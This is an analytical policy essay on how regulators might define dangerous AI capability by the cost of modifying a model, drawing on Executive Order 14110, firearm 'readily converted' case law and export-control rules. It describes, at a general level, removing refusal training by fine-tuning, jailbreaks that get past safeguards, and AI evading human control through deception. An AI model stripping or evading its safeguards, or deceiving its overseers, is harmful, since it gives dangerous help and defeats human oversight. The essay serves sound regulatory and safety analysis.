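# Defining dangerous AI capability by how easily a model can be modified

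## What a standard based on ease of modification has to specify

Governments and AI developers test models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The result depends heavily on which version of the model they test. A commercial language model will usually decline to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. After a brief round of further training, the same model may comply, because it already had the knowledge and the training removed only the refusal. A regulator who judges the model as its developer ships it will see little to worry about. Judging it by what a person with modest time, money and skill could turn it into may lead to the opposite verdict, but requires a more elaborate rule.

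In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured the "safety gap", the difference in a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" before and after its safeguards are removed. They define these capabilities as the ability to give accurate, usable instructions in response to harmful requests. They know of no test that pairs realistic weapons questions with expert answers, and publishing one could itself be hazardous. They therefore estimate the capabilities by multiplying the share of questions a model answers correctly on a multiple-choice proxy for hazardous knowledge by the share of harmful requests it complies with. The gap widened with model size across two families of downloadable models, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which ranged from half a billion to 405 billion parameters. We would expect this if refusal hides knowledge without removing it, since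 larger models generally know more. The estimate is crude, however, because a model that can pick the right answer from a list may not be able to help someone in a laboratory.

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output for a given input. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, whereas users reach a hosted model only through the servers of its developer or a cloud provider. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training a finished model further on a comparatively small set of examples or tasks. Scaffolding is software around the model that supplies tools, memory, repeated attempts or other models to work with, without changing the weights. A safeguard is anything meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. One example is refusal training, which changes the weights so that the model declines harmful requests. Another is a separate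 program that screens questions and answers, which people who run the model on their own machines can leave off. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past safeguards without changing the weights.

Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes to bring out a model's full ability. Observed capability is what the model does with little elicitation, as shipped, with safeguards on and ordinary prompting. Latent capability is what the same model can do after modifications that fall within a stated budget, including fine-tuning, scaffolding, and the removal or bypass of safeguards. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses "latent" more narrowly, for abilities that prompting or steering can bring out, and calls abilities that require explicit training "absent". That distinction is less useful to a regulator, because a small round of training may be easier than devising a clever prompt.

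### The definition in Executive Order 14110

American policy contained a definition of this kind for just under fifteen months. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained, general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically; and evading human control through deception. The definition included models "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards" against the unsafe uses.

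That closing sentence covers a model that already has the ability but has safeguards blocking its use. The phrase about modification also covers a model that would need some training or tools to gain the ability.

The order does not specify how much effort counts as easy modification. It has thirty-three lettered definitions, including "watermarking" and "Open RAN" (an approach to telecommunications equipment), but none for "easily" or "modified". An afternoon's work by a hobbyist and a six-month project at a well-funded laboratory could both arguably qualify. This gap probably drew little attention because the order's reporting duties depended, in the interim, on the cruder test of whether a developer had trained the model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that studied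 open models, adopted the definition unchanged. A note in NTIA's *Glossary* adds that people can remove "superficial safeguards" from open models, but it doesn't specify how much effort counts as easy either.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). His order on frontier models, *Executive Order 14409* (2026) in the Federal Register, bases the threshold on classified cyber benchmarks and does not mention modification.

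### Why every capability claim has conditions

Removing "easily modified" from the standard and regulating only what a model can do would not avoid the need to specify conditions, because what a model can do also depends on conditions. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) draw on the philosophy of human abilities to argue that a model can do something when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". More precisely, there must be some set of background conditions in which, across a range of questions, the model succeeds at the task if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task.

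Harding and Sharadin test whether a model is "trying" to do a task by changing the question, so the term makes no claim about a mind. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If the answer changes when 23 becomes 24, but stays the same when only the wording changes, addition explains the output. A model instructed to always say 57 gives the same answer to the original question, but fails the test because its answer doesn't change with the numbers.

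Background conditions are the things around the model that could have been different, such as the prompt, the filter or the method of sampling answers. A human example is a man called Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries, but not in a badly lit room. He still has the skill when the bad light stops him from using it. On this account, refusal training mostly changes how often a model tries a task and has little effect on how well it does when it tries. A content filter is a background condition, so even a perfect one would only mask the ability. The model would still have the ability in general, but not in that particular deployment.

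Published claims about safeguards show the same dependence. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* estimated that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. The figure would mean very little without the number of attempts. "This model cannot help with a pathogen" is likewise shorthand for a claim about particular prompts, a particular filter and a certain amount of persistence. Observed capability is therefore as conditional as latent capability, though the developer has chosen the conditions under which it is observed.

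Harding and Sharadin raise a difficulty for their own view. If refusal training were so good that no prompt could ever get the model to try a task, most people would say it had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. They mention a possible fix, counting only actions the model has some real likelihood of taking. A rule based on the cost of modification doesn't have to settle whether the model still has the ability. It excludes the model if restoring the behaviour would cost more than anyone under consideration can spend.

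They also treat a fine-tuned model as a different model from the original. On that view, "could be easily modified to exhibit" describes how close the original model is to a dangerous one more than what the original can do. In a footnote, they suggest that the amount of fine-tuning computation needed to elicit a capability might be a natural proxy for how difficult it is to elicit, but they leave the idea to later work.

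### The five parts

The drafter has to specify five things for two evaluators to apply "easily modified" in the same way: the object tested, the modifications allowed, the reference actor and its budget, the threshold for danger, and the baseline.

A standard has to specify which object it assesses, because one product name can cover several things. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with the function that its weights and architecture compute. They treat filters as part of the conditions it runs under, but concede that the boundary is largely a convention. They suggest counting as part of the model whatever stays the same across all evaluations of it. Users can delete a filter that ships with a downloadable model, so the weights alone are the natural object in that case. Users of a hosted model encounter the weights and filter together. "The weights" is also ambiguous, because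 a model can have several sets of them. NTIA distinguishes the weights of the initial pre-trained model from those of intermediate checkpoints and fine-tuned versions. A developer who publishes an early version alongside the finished one may have published a model with no refusal training.

The standard also has to specify which modifications count. The word "modified" alone leaves it unclear whether jailbreaks or better tools are included, since neither changes the weights. Excluding them would miss a good deal, because Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find in the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including letting a model use more computing power while it produces an answer. The list of modifications also has to depend on what access people have to the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility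 Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who removed a hosted model's protections through its developer's own fine-tuning service, but notes that removing them is far cheaper, and irreversible, once the weights are public.

A standard should exclude some modifications. Harding and Sharadin warn against conditions so contrived that a model succeeds by repeating what the user has just told it. A standard that allowed fine-tuning a model on a complete weapon design and then asking for the design would have the same problem. The result would reveal almost nothing about the model, because whoever fine-tuned it already had the design.

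The reference actor is the person or group whose modifications count, with stated skill and resources, and the modification budget caps the money, time, skill, equipment and data that actor may use. Executive Order 14110 mentioned "non-experts" as the people a dangerous model would help, but it did not say who does the modifying, and that need not be the same people. Dombrowski and colleagues describe a well-meaning developer who fine-tunes an open model for ordinary purposes, accidentally weakens its safeguards and publishes the result, which malicious users can then download. Because novices can also download a model that a skilled person has modified and published, a rule meant to keep dangerous help from them may need an expert as its reference actor, at least where weights are public.

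A threshold for dangerous capability consists of a test, a score on it and a required degree of reliability. In most evaluations an occasional success counts for little, but Harding and Sharadin point out that for some harmful outputs, even one situation in which the model produces them may be cause for concern. If a model wrote working attack code only one time in fifty, an attacker could run it fifty times. Scores are also hard to set. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing before release could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. "Meaningful help" is a reasonable concern, but the phrase does not specify a score that testers could use.

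The baseline is what the reference actor could already do without the model. A standard needs one because "lowering the barrier" is a comparison. NTIA likewise framed its 2024 conclusions on open weights in terms of marginal risk.

### Latent capability and cost to threshold

With those parts specified, two quantities express the standard. Let *S*(*M*) be the score of model *M* on the dangerous-task test, *m*(*M*) the model after modification *m*, and *c*(*m*) the cost of that modification to the reference actor. Leaving the model unchanged counts as a modification with zero cost.

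Latent capability at budget *B* is the best score over all allowed modifications that cost at most *B*:

$$L_B(M) = \max_{m\,:\,c(m)\le B} S(m(M))$$

Cost to threshold is the cost of the cheapest allowed modification that brings the score up to *T*:

$$C_T(M) = \min_{m\,:\,S(m(M))\ge T} c(m)$$

Latent capability at budget *B* reaches *T* exactly when the cost to threshold is no more than *B*, so a legislature could write the rule using either measure. Cost to threshold is more informative because it shows how close a model came to the line, which matters if modification gets cheaper every year.

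In *LLM Capability Limits*, a student's preprint, Liu (2026) defines a similar pair in decision-theoretic terms: the set of decision rules a system can carry out within a budget *s*, and the smallest budget at which an upgraded system recovers what its predecessor could do. Liu's budgets mostly cover running a system (tokens, time, memory, tool calls) rather than modifying it, so the similarity is in form. Still, one of the theorems is a useful warning that a system with more ability in the long run can do strictly worse than its predecessor at a given budget.

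Two imaginary models, Alder and Birch, take a test that multiplies accuracy by willingness to comply, as Dombrowski and colleagues do. Alder gets 80% of the hazardous questions right and complies with 10% of harmful requests, so it scores 8. Birch is a larger model whose developer kept specialist material out of its training data. It gets 32% right and complies with 25% of requests, so it also scores 8. In this example, the threshold for dangerous capability is 60.

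| Best available modification (all figures invented) | Cost | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 8 | 8 |
| Scaffolding only | $400 | 12 | 10 |
| Fine-tuning that removes refusals | $2,000 | 76 | 30 |
| The same, plus training on specialist material | $300,000 | 80 | 48 |
| Large-scale retraining | $40 million | 88 | 92 |

Alder and Birch are equally capable as released. At a budget of $10,000, Alder's latent capability is 76 and Birch's is 30, so the rule covers only Alder. Alder's cost to threshold is $2,000 and Birch's is $40 million. They differ because Alder's developer trained the model not to reveal the relevant knowledge, while Birch's developer kept that knowledge out of the model. At the top of the budget range, Birch, the larger model, has the higher latent capability, which is an example of the problem Liu warns about.

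If the drafter had left out the budget, both models would have reached the threshold, and so would practically any model of reasonable size. Harding and Sharadin explain that fine-tuning an existing model and training a new one from the old weights differ only in degree. With enough data and computing power, someone could overwrite everything the original developer put in, leaving only the model's architecture. With a budget of zero, the regulator would be back to judging models by their observed capability, and Alder would fall outside the definition. The word "easily" was the order's only protection against both extremes.

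The table expresses every budget in dollars, but money, weeks of work, expertise and access to specialist data do not trade against each other at any fixed rate. Latent capability still makes sense with several separate limits, because the modification has to stay within all of them. Cost to threshold becomes awkward, since one route may take little money but rare skill, while another takes only time and a lot of money. Liu defines the least restoring budget only for a single scale of resource. A regulator has to either choose an exchange rate to get one number or report several resource requirements side by side.

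A tester cannot try every modification, so the best score found so far is a lower bound on latent capability, and the cost of the cheapest successful modification found so far is an upper bound on the cost of reaching the threshold. Unless the test is faulty, for example because its answers were in the training data, an incomplete search can make a model look safer than it is, but not more dangerous.

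## Time, skill and tools: how firearm law defines "readily converted"

In 1968, Congress wrote a test based on ease of modification into each of the country's two main gun statutes, and American courts have been deciding how much work counts as easy ever since. The Gun Control Act defines a firearm as any weapon, including a starter gun, that "will or is designed to or may readily be converted to" fire a projectile by means of an explosive. Businesses that make or sell firearms must have a federal licence, put serial numbers on their guns, keep sales records and run background checks on buyers. The National Firearms Act of 1934 controls machine guns and a few other weapons much more strictly. Since 1968, its definition of a machine gun has included a weapon that "can be readily restored to shoot" automatically, meaning more than one shot per pull of the trigger.

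Both phrases cover objects that do not yet work as guns, because a law limited to working guns would have been easy to evade. The manufacturer of a starter gun, which fires blanks at sporting events, blocks the barrel, but a buyer could unblock it at home. The Treasury had let veterans and collectors keep deactivated machine guns as war trophies without registering them, and an owner who reversed the deactivation would have had a working machine gun that no authority knew about.

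"Restored" suggests giving an object back an ability it once had, and "converted" suggests giving it a new one. The distinction fits language models fairly well. Removing refusal training is close to restoration, because the knowledge is still in the weights, while teaching a model specialist material that its developer left out is closer to conversion. But American law has given this difference little weight, and the factors that federal regulators now use for "converted" come from a case about the word "restored".

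### Hours of work in the machine-gun cases

Congress did not define "readily" in either statute, so judges have interpreted it case by case, mostly by looking at how long the work would take. In *United States v. Smith* (1973), the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit held that a machine gun met the test even though restoring it would take about an eight-hour working day in a properly equipped machine shop. In *United States v. One TRW, Model M14* (2006), a forfeiture case, the Sixth Circuit held that a military-pattern rifle was readily restorable when it had all the necessary parts and needed no more than six hours' work. The Ninth Circuit reached the same conclusion that year about another M14 that needed two hours' work with ordinary tools. In *United States v. Dodson* (2013), the work took ninety minutes.

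Starter guns are at the low end of the range of conversion times. The Second Circuit considered a shipment of more than 16,000 of them in 1971, each of which took no more than twelve minutes to convert. The time that courts have accepted as "ready" therefore varies by a factor of forty, and none of these decisions sets a maximum.

A federal district court in Washington ruled against the government in *United States v. Seven Miscellaneous Firearms* (1980). Restoring the guns required a master gunsmith and about $65,000 worth of tools, and those requirements were more of an obstacle than the time involved. The ruling is hard to reconcile with *Smith*, in which the court assumed the hypothetical restorer could use a whole machine shop. Conversion time also depends on skill, so courts need to specify who is doing the work. Evidence in these cases usually comes from firearms experts, and a job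 that takes an expert six hours might take a beginner weeks.

The Sixth Circuit treated "readily" as a relative term and listed eight considerations for applying it, including the time needed and the risk of ruining the gun. It did not set a limit in hours. Sixteen years later, the federal firearms agency copied the list into a regulation almost word for word.

### The eight factors in the 2022 rule

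The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) issued its rule in April 2022 because companies had begun selling kits that people could assemble into guns at home. The Supreme Court described the history in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). In 1968 the milling equipment, materials and designs needed to make a reliable gun cost too much for individuals, but 3D printing and reinforced polymers changed that. Many sellers treated their kits as outside the Gun Control Act, so buyers could get them without a background check and the finished guns had no serial numbers. Police sent about 1,600 of these "ghost guns" to the federal government for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. Congress had not changed the definition of a firearm in the meantime, but conversion had become cheaper.

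The rule covers kits that a buyer can readily turn into a working gun. It also covers a partially complete "frame or receiver", the main structural part of a gun, which the Act treats as a firearm even when sold separately. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) quotes the rule's definition of "readily", which requires the work to be "fairly or reasonably efficient, quick, and easy", even if some other method would be better. ATF then weighs the eight factors.

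Time is how long the work takes, and ease is how difficult it is. A simple job can still be slow. Expertise is the knowledge and skill the work requires, and equipment is the tools it requires. Parts availability is whether the person needs parts that didn't come with the item and how easily they could get them. Expense is what the work costs. Scope is how much the item has to change before it is finished. Feasibility is whether the work would damage or destroy the item, or leave it malfunctioning.

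Most of the first six factors are resources that a modification budget would limit. ATF named these resources but gave no amounts, did not rank them and left the list open to additions. Two examiners could therefore disagree about whether a kit that needs four hours and a drill press qualifies, without either misreading the rule.

ATF's rule does not cover raw material, such as an unformed block of metal, until it becomes "clearly identifiable" as an unfinished part of a weapon. Examiners may also consider whatever the seller provides with the part, including instructions, marketing materials and jigs, which are guides that hold a tool in the right place. Before 2022, ATF looked only at the part itself.

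The definition of "readily" has not changed since. The Trump administration ordered a review of all firearm regulations, and in 2026 ATF published a large package of proposals. Mondaq's *ATF Announces Historic Firearms Regulatory Reform Package Emphasizing Modernization and Burden Reduction* lists one proposal that affects the 2022 rule. It would replace the rule's requirement to keep sales records indefinitely with a fixed period, possibly 20 or 30 years. ATF's *New Era of Reform Questions and Answers*, last updated on May 7, 2026, describes a continuing legal review of the definitions and says the agency will propose changes if it decides they are needed.

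### *Bondi v. VanDerStok*

Gun manufacturers and hobbyists sued before the rule took effect. They argued that the Gun Control Act could not cover parts kits or unfinished frames at all, and two lower courts agreed. In March 2025 the Supreme Court reversed those rulings by seven votes to two.

Justice Gorsuch's majority opinion relies heavily on one product, Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" kit, which contained every component of a semiautomatic pistol. In an ATF test, a person who had never seen the kit before assembled a gun from it in 21 minutes, using common tools and publicly available YouTube videos. This was a single trial, and the opinion does not describe the tester's background, so the tester may have had experience with other guns.

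The majority first had to decide whether the kit was a "weapon". Gorsuch called the word an artifact noun, a name for something people make for a purpose, and observed that English speakers often use such nouns for unfinished things. A novelist may ask a friend's opinion of a new novel that is still a manuscript, and someone may talk about the table they just bought at IKEA when it still needs hours of assembly. The kit's purpose was just as obvious, especially from its name.

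Gorsuch did not set a time limit for ready conversion. Congress had named starter guns in the definition, and because their barrels are blocked, they could qualify only by being readily convertible. An earlier appeals court had found that a person without specialized knowledge could convert one in less than an hour with a power tool from a hardware store. The Polymer80 kit required no more time, effort, skill or special equipment, so it qualified too. This comparison avoids having to weigh time against skill if the new item is at least as easy to convert as the named one on every count, but it doesn't resolve cases where the new item takes longer and needs less skill.

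The majority applied similar reasoning to Polymer80's unfinished frame, which the record suggested a novice could complete within minutes. It also relied on ATF's decades-long practice of regulating some unfinished frames, a practice the plaintiffs said they did not object to.

The ruling is narrower than the vote suggests. The plaintiffs had brought a facial challenge, attacking the rule as a whole before ATF had applied it to any particular product. The majority assumed that the rule could survive such a challenge even if some applications of it were invalid, so the government needed only some kits to qualify. Gorsuch compared the harder cases to the puzzle about removing grains from a heap of sand. At some point a kit is too incomplete to fairly be called a weapon, but the Court did not have to locate that point. It also left open how much weight ATF may give to jigs and instructions.

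Justice Thomas argued in dissent that Congress had written "readily be converted" into the clause about weapons and left it out of the clause about frames and receivers. ATF had taken the same view in a court filing as recently as 2021. He also objected to classifying a piece of metal by what is sold with it, and reproduced two photographs of unfinished receivers that were identical except that one came with a jig and drill bits. He thought the facial-challenge standard made no sense for a definition. If a statute defined motorcycles as two-wheeled and an agency added "any motorized vehicle", the agency's definition would obviously be wrong, even though it would still be right about motorcycles. Justice Alito, in a separate dissent, objected that the parties had never properly argued about that standard. He also read the majority as allowing ATF to regulate only kits that are very nearly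 assembled, but Justice Sotomayor rejected that reading in her concurrence.

Thomas's most far-reaching objection concerns the AR-15, a semiautomatic rifle that millions of Americans own lawfully. Judge Oldham had pointed out in the court below that people can convert these rifles to automatic fire cheaply and fairly easily. He reasoned that if an object already counts as whatever its owner could readily turn it into, these owners are "felons-in-waiting". Gorsuch answered that the National Firearms Act is a separate statute with different wording, and that the government had disclaimed any such reading. That reassures rifle owners but does not explain why the same reasoning shouldn't apply to their rifles. The AR-15 is the closest firearm equivalent to a general-purpose AI model because it is a finished, popular and mostly harmless product that can fairly easily be made much more dangerous.

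The word "weapon" in the Gun Control Act helps exclude harmless items. Some industrial tools and toy guns also use an explosive to fire a projectile, but the Supreme Court noted that ATF has no authority over them because they are not instruments of combat. The agency also conceded that it cannot regulate separate triggers, barrels or magazines. The first test is therefore an object's purpose, and the second is how easily it can be converted. A language model is meant to answer almost any question, so its purpose cannot exclude harmless models in the same way, and the threshold and the baseline would have to do so instead.

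### Vagueness

Justice Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, admitted that "the line is not entirely clear", although a violation can lead to prison. He was partly reassured that most violations of the Act must be willful, which means the government has to prove that the seller knew the conduct was unlawful. A background check violation requires only knowledge of the facts, and he thought a prosecution for one might fail for lack of fair notice. Justice Sotomayor was less worried because manufacturers can ask ATF to classify a product before they sell it, and many have done so for years.

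After the case returned to Texas, the challengers raised constitutional claims that the justices had not considered. In Defense Distributed's *DD's Reply ISO MPI* (2025), lawyers for a seller of unfinished gun parts argued that the "readily" test had only "vacuous metrics" and that no one knew what the rule covered. On August 17, 2026, District Judge Reed O'Connor agreed, holding that the rule violated the right to bear arms and was too vague to satisfy the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, according to Reuters' *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026). According to Josh C's *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era ‘Ghost Gun’ Rule Unconstitutional*, O'Connor found the rule vague because its eight factors are not exhaustive, it has no firm threshold for weighing them, and applying them comes down to "guesswork and intuition". He also found "clearly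 identifiable" too vague, because it places the line at some unknown point between a block of metal and a finished gun.

This is one trial judge's opinion, and it has little practical effect. O'Connor blocked enforcement only for Defense Distributed, the Second Amendment Foundation and the foundation's members, and only for certain Defense Distributed products. The rule otherwise remains in force. However, Knighton (2026), in *Frame and Receiver Ruling May Have Ramifications Beyond 'Ghost Guns'*, a column on a gun-rights site, suggests that other firearm laws using words such as "readily" may now be open to the same legal challenge.

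The vagueness part of the ruling is plainly relevant to AI models, though the gun-rights part has no obvious bearing on them. Executive Order 14110 did not define "easily", which was tolerable while the main consequence was a duty to report to the government. The missing definition would be a much more serious defect if the consequence were a criminal penalty or a ban on release.

An unclear legal line is even harder to apply when enforcement is automated. Schwaar (2026), in *What This Week's Texas Ruling Means for New York's 3D Printer Gun*, discusses a New York law intended to stop 3D printers from making guns. She points out that printer manufacturers may have to write software that applies a legal distinction the courts have not settled. An AI developer that wanted to check each new version of a model automatically would have the same problem, because eight unweighted factors do not give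 a program the cut-off it needs.

### Sellers who stop just short

A clear line also has a weakness, because sellers can design products that fall just short of it. The Congressional Research Service notes that unfinished receivers go by the trade name "80%" receivers. ATF had not previously considered some of these parts complete enough to regulate, so companies could sell them without serial numbers or background checks. JSD (2024), a kit seller defending a lawsuit, argued that it had sold inoperable parts with an unfinished frame, which nobody could assemble into a firearm as sold.

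That was probably true, and it shows why the condition of the object is a poor measure by itself. As long as ATF looked only at the part, a seller could leave one operation undone and then supply a jig that made it trivial. Counting the jig prevents this, but it creates the oddity Thomas complained about, in which two identical pieces of metal have different legal status. The difference is less strange under a test based on the work remaining, because the buyer who also gets the jig has less left to do.

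ATF's rule on accompanying materials covers only what the seller makes available. Applied to software, a rule like this would leave a large gap, because the developer of an open-weight model doesn't need to publish instructions for removing the model's refusals if strangers will do so within a week. The 21-minute test in *VanDerStok* is a better guide because the person assembling the gun used public videos, as any buyer could.

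### The British and Californian tests

Two other legislatures have written tests with fewer factors for an examiner to weigh. Britain's Firearms Act 1982 applies to imitation guns that look like real ones and are "readily convertible" into them. An imitation meets the test if a person can convert it without special skill in making or adapting firearms, and using only the kind of tools that people commonly use for building and maintenance in their own homes. The Act gives a defence to owners who did not know, and had no reason to suspect, that the imitation was convertible.

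The reference actor is therefore a householder who does odd jobs, and British courts do not have to balance skill against equipment. But the test sets no limit on time or money. An imitation firearm would qualify even if an amateur needed three months to convert it. One that only a gunsmith had the skill to convert would not qualify, even if the work took ten minutes. The test also becomes stricter as the range of tools in ordinary homes grows, without Parliament amending the law.

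New evidence can also change a product's legal status after people have bought it, even if the product itself stays the same. Adults in Britain could buy several Turkish makes of blank-firing pistol without a licence until tests by the police and the National Crime Agency found them readily convertible. Police forces then ran an amnesty in February 2025 so that owners could hand them in. An open-weight model could be reclassified similarly if someone found an easier way to modify it, but its developer could not collect the copies.

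California's AB 1127, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, bars licensed dealers from selling "machinegun-convertible" pistols from July 1, 2026. To meet the definition, a semiautomatic pistol must have a trigger bar of a particular shape, and a person must be able to convert the pistol by attaching a ready-made converter by hand or with common household tools, without further machining. A manufacturer can tell from a drawing whether its pistol has that trigger bar, so this part of the definition is easier to apply than ATF's factors.

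The bill's treatment of the converter is its most useful part for AI. Making a converter from scratch may take skill, and federal law already treats a part made solely for converting guns into machine guns as a machine gun. But California's legislators assumed that the person doing the conversion would already have one, because converters circulate widely despite the ban. They therefore measured only the difficulty of the last step, installing the converter. Their law restricts a lawful product because of an illegal accessory made by someone else, which is roughly the outcome that Gorsuch assured AR-15 owners they need not fear.

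The National Rifle Association and other gun-rights groups sued in federal court within days of the signing. They describe the law as a ban on Glock-style handguns, which are among the most popular in the country, and argue that the Second Amendment protects weapons in common lawful use. Glock announced the same month that it would replace much of its range with a new series, which many observers saw as a response to the pressure over converters. If the new pistols are harder to convert, Glock has also designed a product to fall just outside a legal definition, but with the opposite result from the 80% receiver. A seller who does this may be evading the definition or complying with it, depending on how much work is left for the buyer.

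### What carries over to software

All of these tests measure the work needed to convert each gun. If one conversion takes eight hours, as in *Smith*, a thousand take 8,000 hours. But once someone has spent eight hours modifying an open-weight model and published the result, other users only need to download it.

Time, expertise and expense measure how hard a modification is for the first person who makes it, but they are much less informative about everyone else, who can copy the result. The British test would therefore work badly for open weights. It would exempt a model that only a specialist could modify, and the exemption would last until a specialist published a modified version, after which nobody else would need any skill. A more informative measure of time for these models is how long a modified copy is likely to take to appear in public. Hosted models are more like guns, because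 users who get past the safeguards do not get a copy of the weights, and the developer may be able to block the method.

The equipment factor applies only partly to AI models. The expensive hardware for fine-tuning is not a common household tool, but anyone with a payment card can rent it by the hour, so the main limit is money. The availability of parts applies almost unchanged. For a model, the parts are training data, ready-made software and files of weight changes that a user can apply to the original model, and their availability can change in a day. A tester following California's approach would start with whatever is already in circulation and measure only the work that remains.

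A failed attempt is a smaller obstacle to modifying a model than to converting a firearm. A clumsy attempt can ruin a receiver blank, and the buyer then needs another one. Failed fine-tuning uses computing time but leaves the original file untouched, so a method that works one time in ten may still be easy enough.

Scope is the least useful of the eight factors for AI models. An examiner can see how much metal must still be removed from a receiver, but no comparable inspection of a model's weights shows how far the model is from a dangerous ability. Counting how many weights changed would not help much either, because a small adjustment can remove a model's refusals while a large one may have no relevant effect.

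The feasibility factor also applies well to AI models. Just as a careless conversion can leave a gun that jams or bursts, fine-tuning can leave a model that complies with every request but gets more answers wrong than before. A tester can check for this by giving the original and modified models the same difficult but harmless tasks and comparing their scores.

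## Limits that can be switched off: how export control rates a product

Export control officials often have to rate a finished product whose use or functions have been limited, whereas a firearms examiner estimates how much work is left on an unfinished one. A drone's operator may have agreed not to fly it beyond a certain distance, or a router may ship with its encryption turned off. If the officials decide that the limit counts, the product can go abroad with few formalities. Otherwise, the exporter may need a government licence. An AI developer who points to refusal training is likewise asking for a limit to count when the model is rated.

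The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of goods, software and technology with possible military uses. Each entry has a code and describes items mostly by their technical characteristics. Many entries follow lists negotiated by groups of governments.

### Range and payload

One of those groups is the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), whose members try to limit the spread of missiles and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction. It is an informal arrangement, not a treaty, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *MTCR Fact Sheet* (2020). Members apply the strictest controls to Category I, which includes any complete rocket or drone that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. They have more discretion over Category II, which includes systems that can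 fly 300 kilometres with a smaller load.

The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) defines range as the greatest distance a system can travel in stable flight. Evaluators calculate it from the design, assuming full tanks, and disregard "operational restrictions, limitations imposed by telemetry, data links or other external constraints". For a drone, they assume a one-way trip on the most fuel-efficient flight profile, with no wind. The law firm Wiggin and Dana points out that operators usually quote the distance a drone can fly out and safely return, while the US Munitions List, a separate list for military items, uses the annex's one-way definition. A drone whose operator quotes 250 kilometres may therefore have a range of 500 under the one-way definition.

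Governments reviewing an export also have to take account of the ability to trade range against payload. Suppose that an imaginary survey drone can lift 900 kilograms of fuel and payload together and burns one kilogram of fuel per kilometre. The manufacturer sells it with 400 kilograms of instruments and 500 kilograms of fuel, and its radio link reaches 150 kilometres. According to the brochure, then, it carries 400 kilograms over 150 kilometres, which is below both Category I limits. But with a payload of *p* kilograms, its one-way range in kilometres is

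$$R(p) = 900 - p$$

With the instruments aboard, the range is 500 kilometres, because the radio link doesn't count. If the owner replaces 100 kilograms of fuel with 100 kilograms of cargo, the drone carries 500 kilograms over 400 kilometres, which puts it in Category I. A smaller drone that lifts 700 kilograms in total would reach 300 kilometres with the same instruments but only 200 with a 500-kilogram load, so it would stay in Category II. (Real fuel consumption varies with weight, and the airframe would need room for the extra cargo.)

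Officials are in effect measuring latent capability, but the only modifications they allow are changes to what the drone carries and how its owner flies it. The annex doesn't limit how much money or time these changes can take. It seems to exclude a bigger engine or a new wing, since either would change the design that evaluators start from.

The definition of payload depends partly on how easily parts can be removed. For most drones, payload includes recovery equipment such as parachutes if someone can remove it "without violating the structural integrity of the vehicle". Presumably the drafters reasoned that an owner could replace the parachute with a weapon of the same weight.

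For an AI model, terms of use, regional blocks and query caps look like operational restrictions, so an evaluator following the missile rule would disregard them. Refusal training is harder to classify because it is part of the weights, and a developer could reasonably call it a design characteristic. The parachute test is more useful here, since the evaluator would check whether someone can remove the refusals and still have a working model.

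The annex also places a system in Category I if it contains a Category I item, unless that item "cannot be separated, removed or duplicated". Anyone who holds a model's weights can duplicate them, so a similar rule for software would give a harmless product the rating of any dangerous open-weight model inside it.

### Encryption behind a key

Export rules for encryption can treat a product more leniently if its encryption is locked. Manufacturers often sell network equipment with features that customers pay to unlock later, and strong encryption can be one of them. Entry 5A002 of the Commerce Control List, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), covers equipment designed to keep data confidential with strong encryption. For ordinary symmetric ciphers, that means a key longer than 56 bits. The entry applies if customers can already use the encryption or could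 turn it on without a secure form of what the rules call "cryptographic activation".

Cryptographic activation is the manufacturer's mechanism for enabling a product's encryption, tied uniquely to one unit or one customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Cryptographic Activation* explains that a router whose encryption needs a licence key falls outside the entry until someone activates the encryption. If the activation mechanism is not secure, the router falls within the entry from the start, even if no customer has ever turned the encryption on.

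The requirement that the lock be secure appears to be fairly recent. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, an earlier note exempted products whose encryption could be made usable only through cryptographic activation, and a rewording that followed international changes in 2016 kept the same scope. In December 2020, a correction in the Federal Register (2020) replaced that text with the current wording. Under the older text, a manufacturer with a weak licence check could at least have argued that the check was enough.

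Entry 5A002 also covers any "cryptographic activation token", an item designed to turn an uncontrolled product into a controlled one or to add controlled functions to a product already on the list. Exporters must provide technical details on request so that officials can check whether the encryption works without activation.

This arrangement would suit a hosted model whose developer enables certain biology or hacking functions only for vetted customers, through credentials tied to each customer. It would not count refusal training in an open-weight model as a limit, because the developer holds no key and anyone able to fine-tune the model can undo the training. The comparison is imperfect even for hosted models, because a filter that blocks most dangerous requests may let some through, while a router's encryption stays off until the key arrives.

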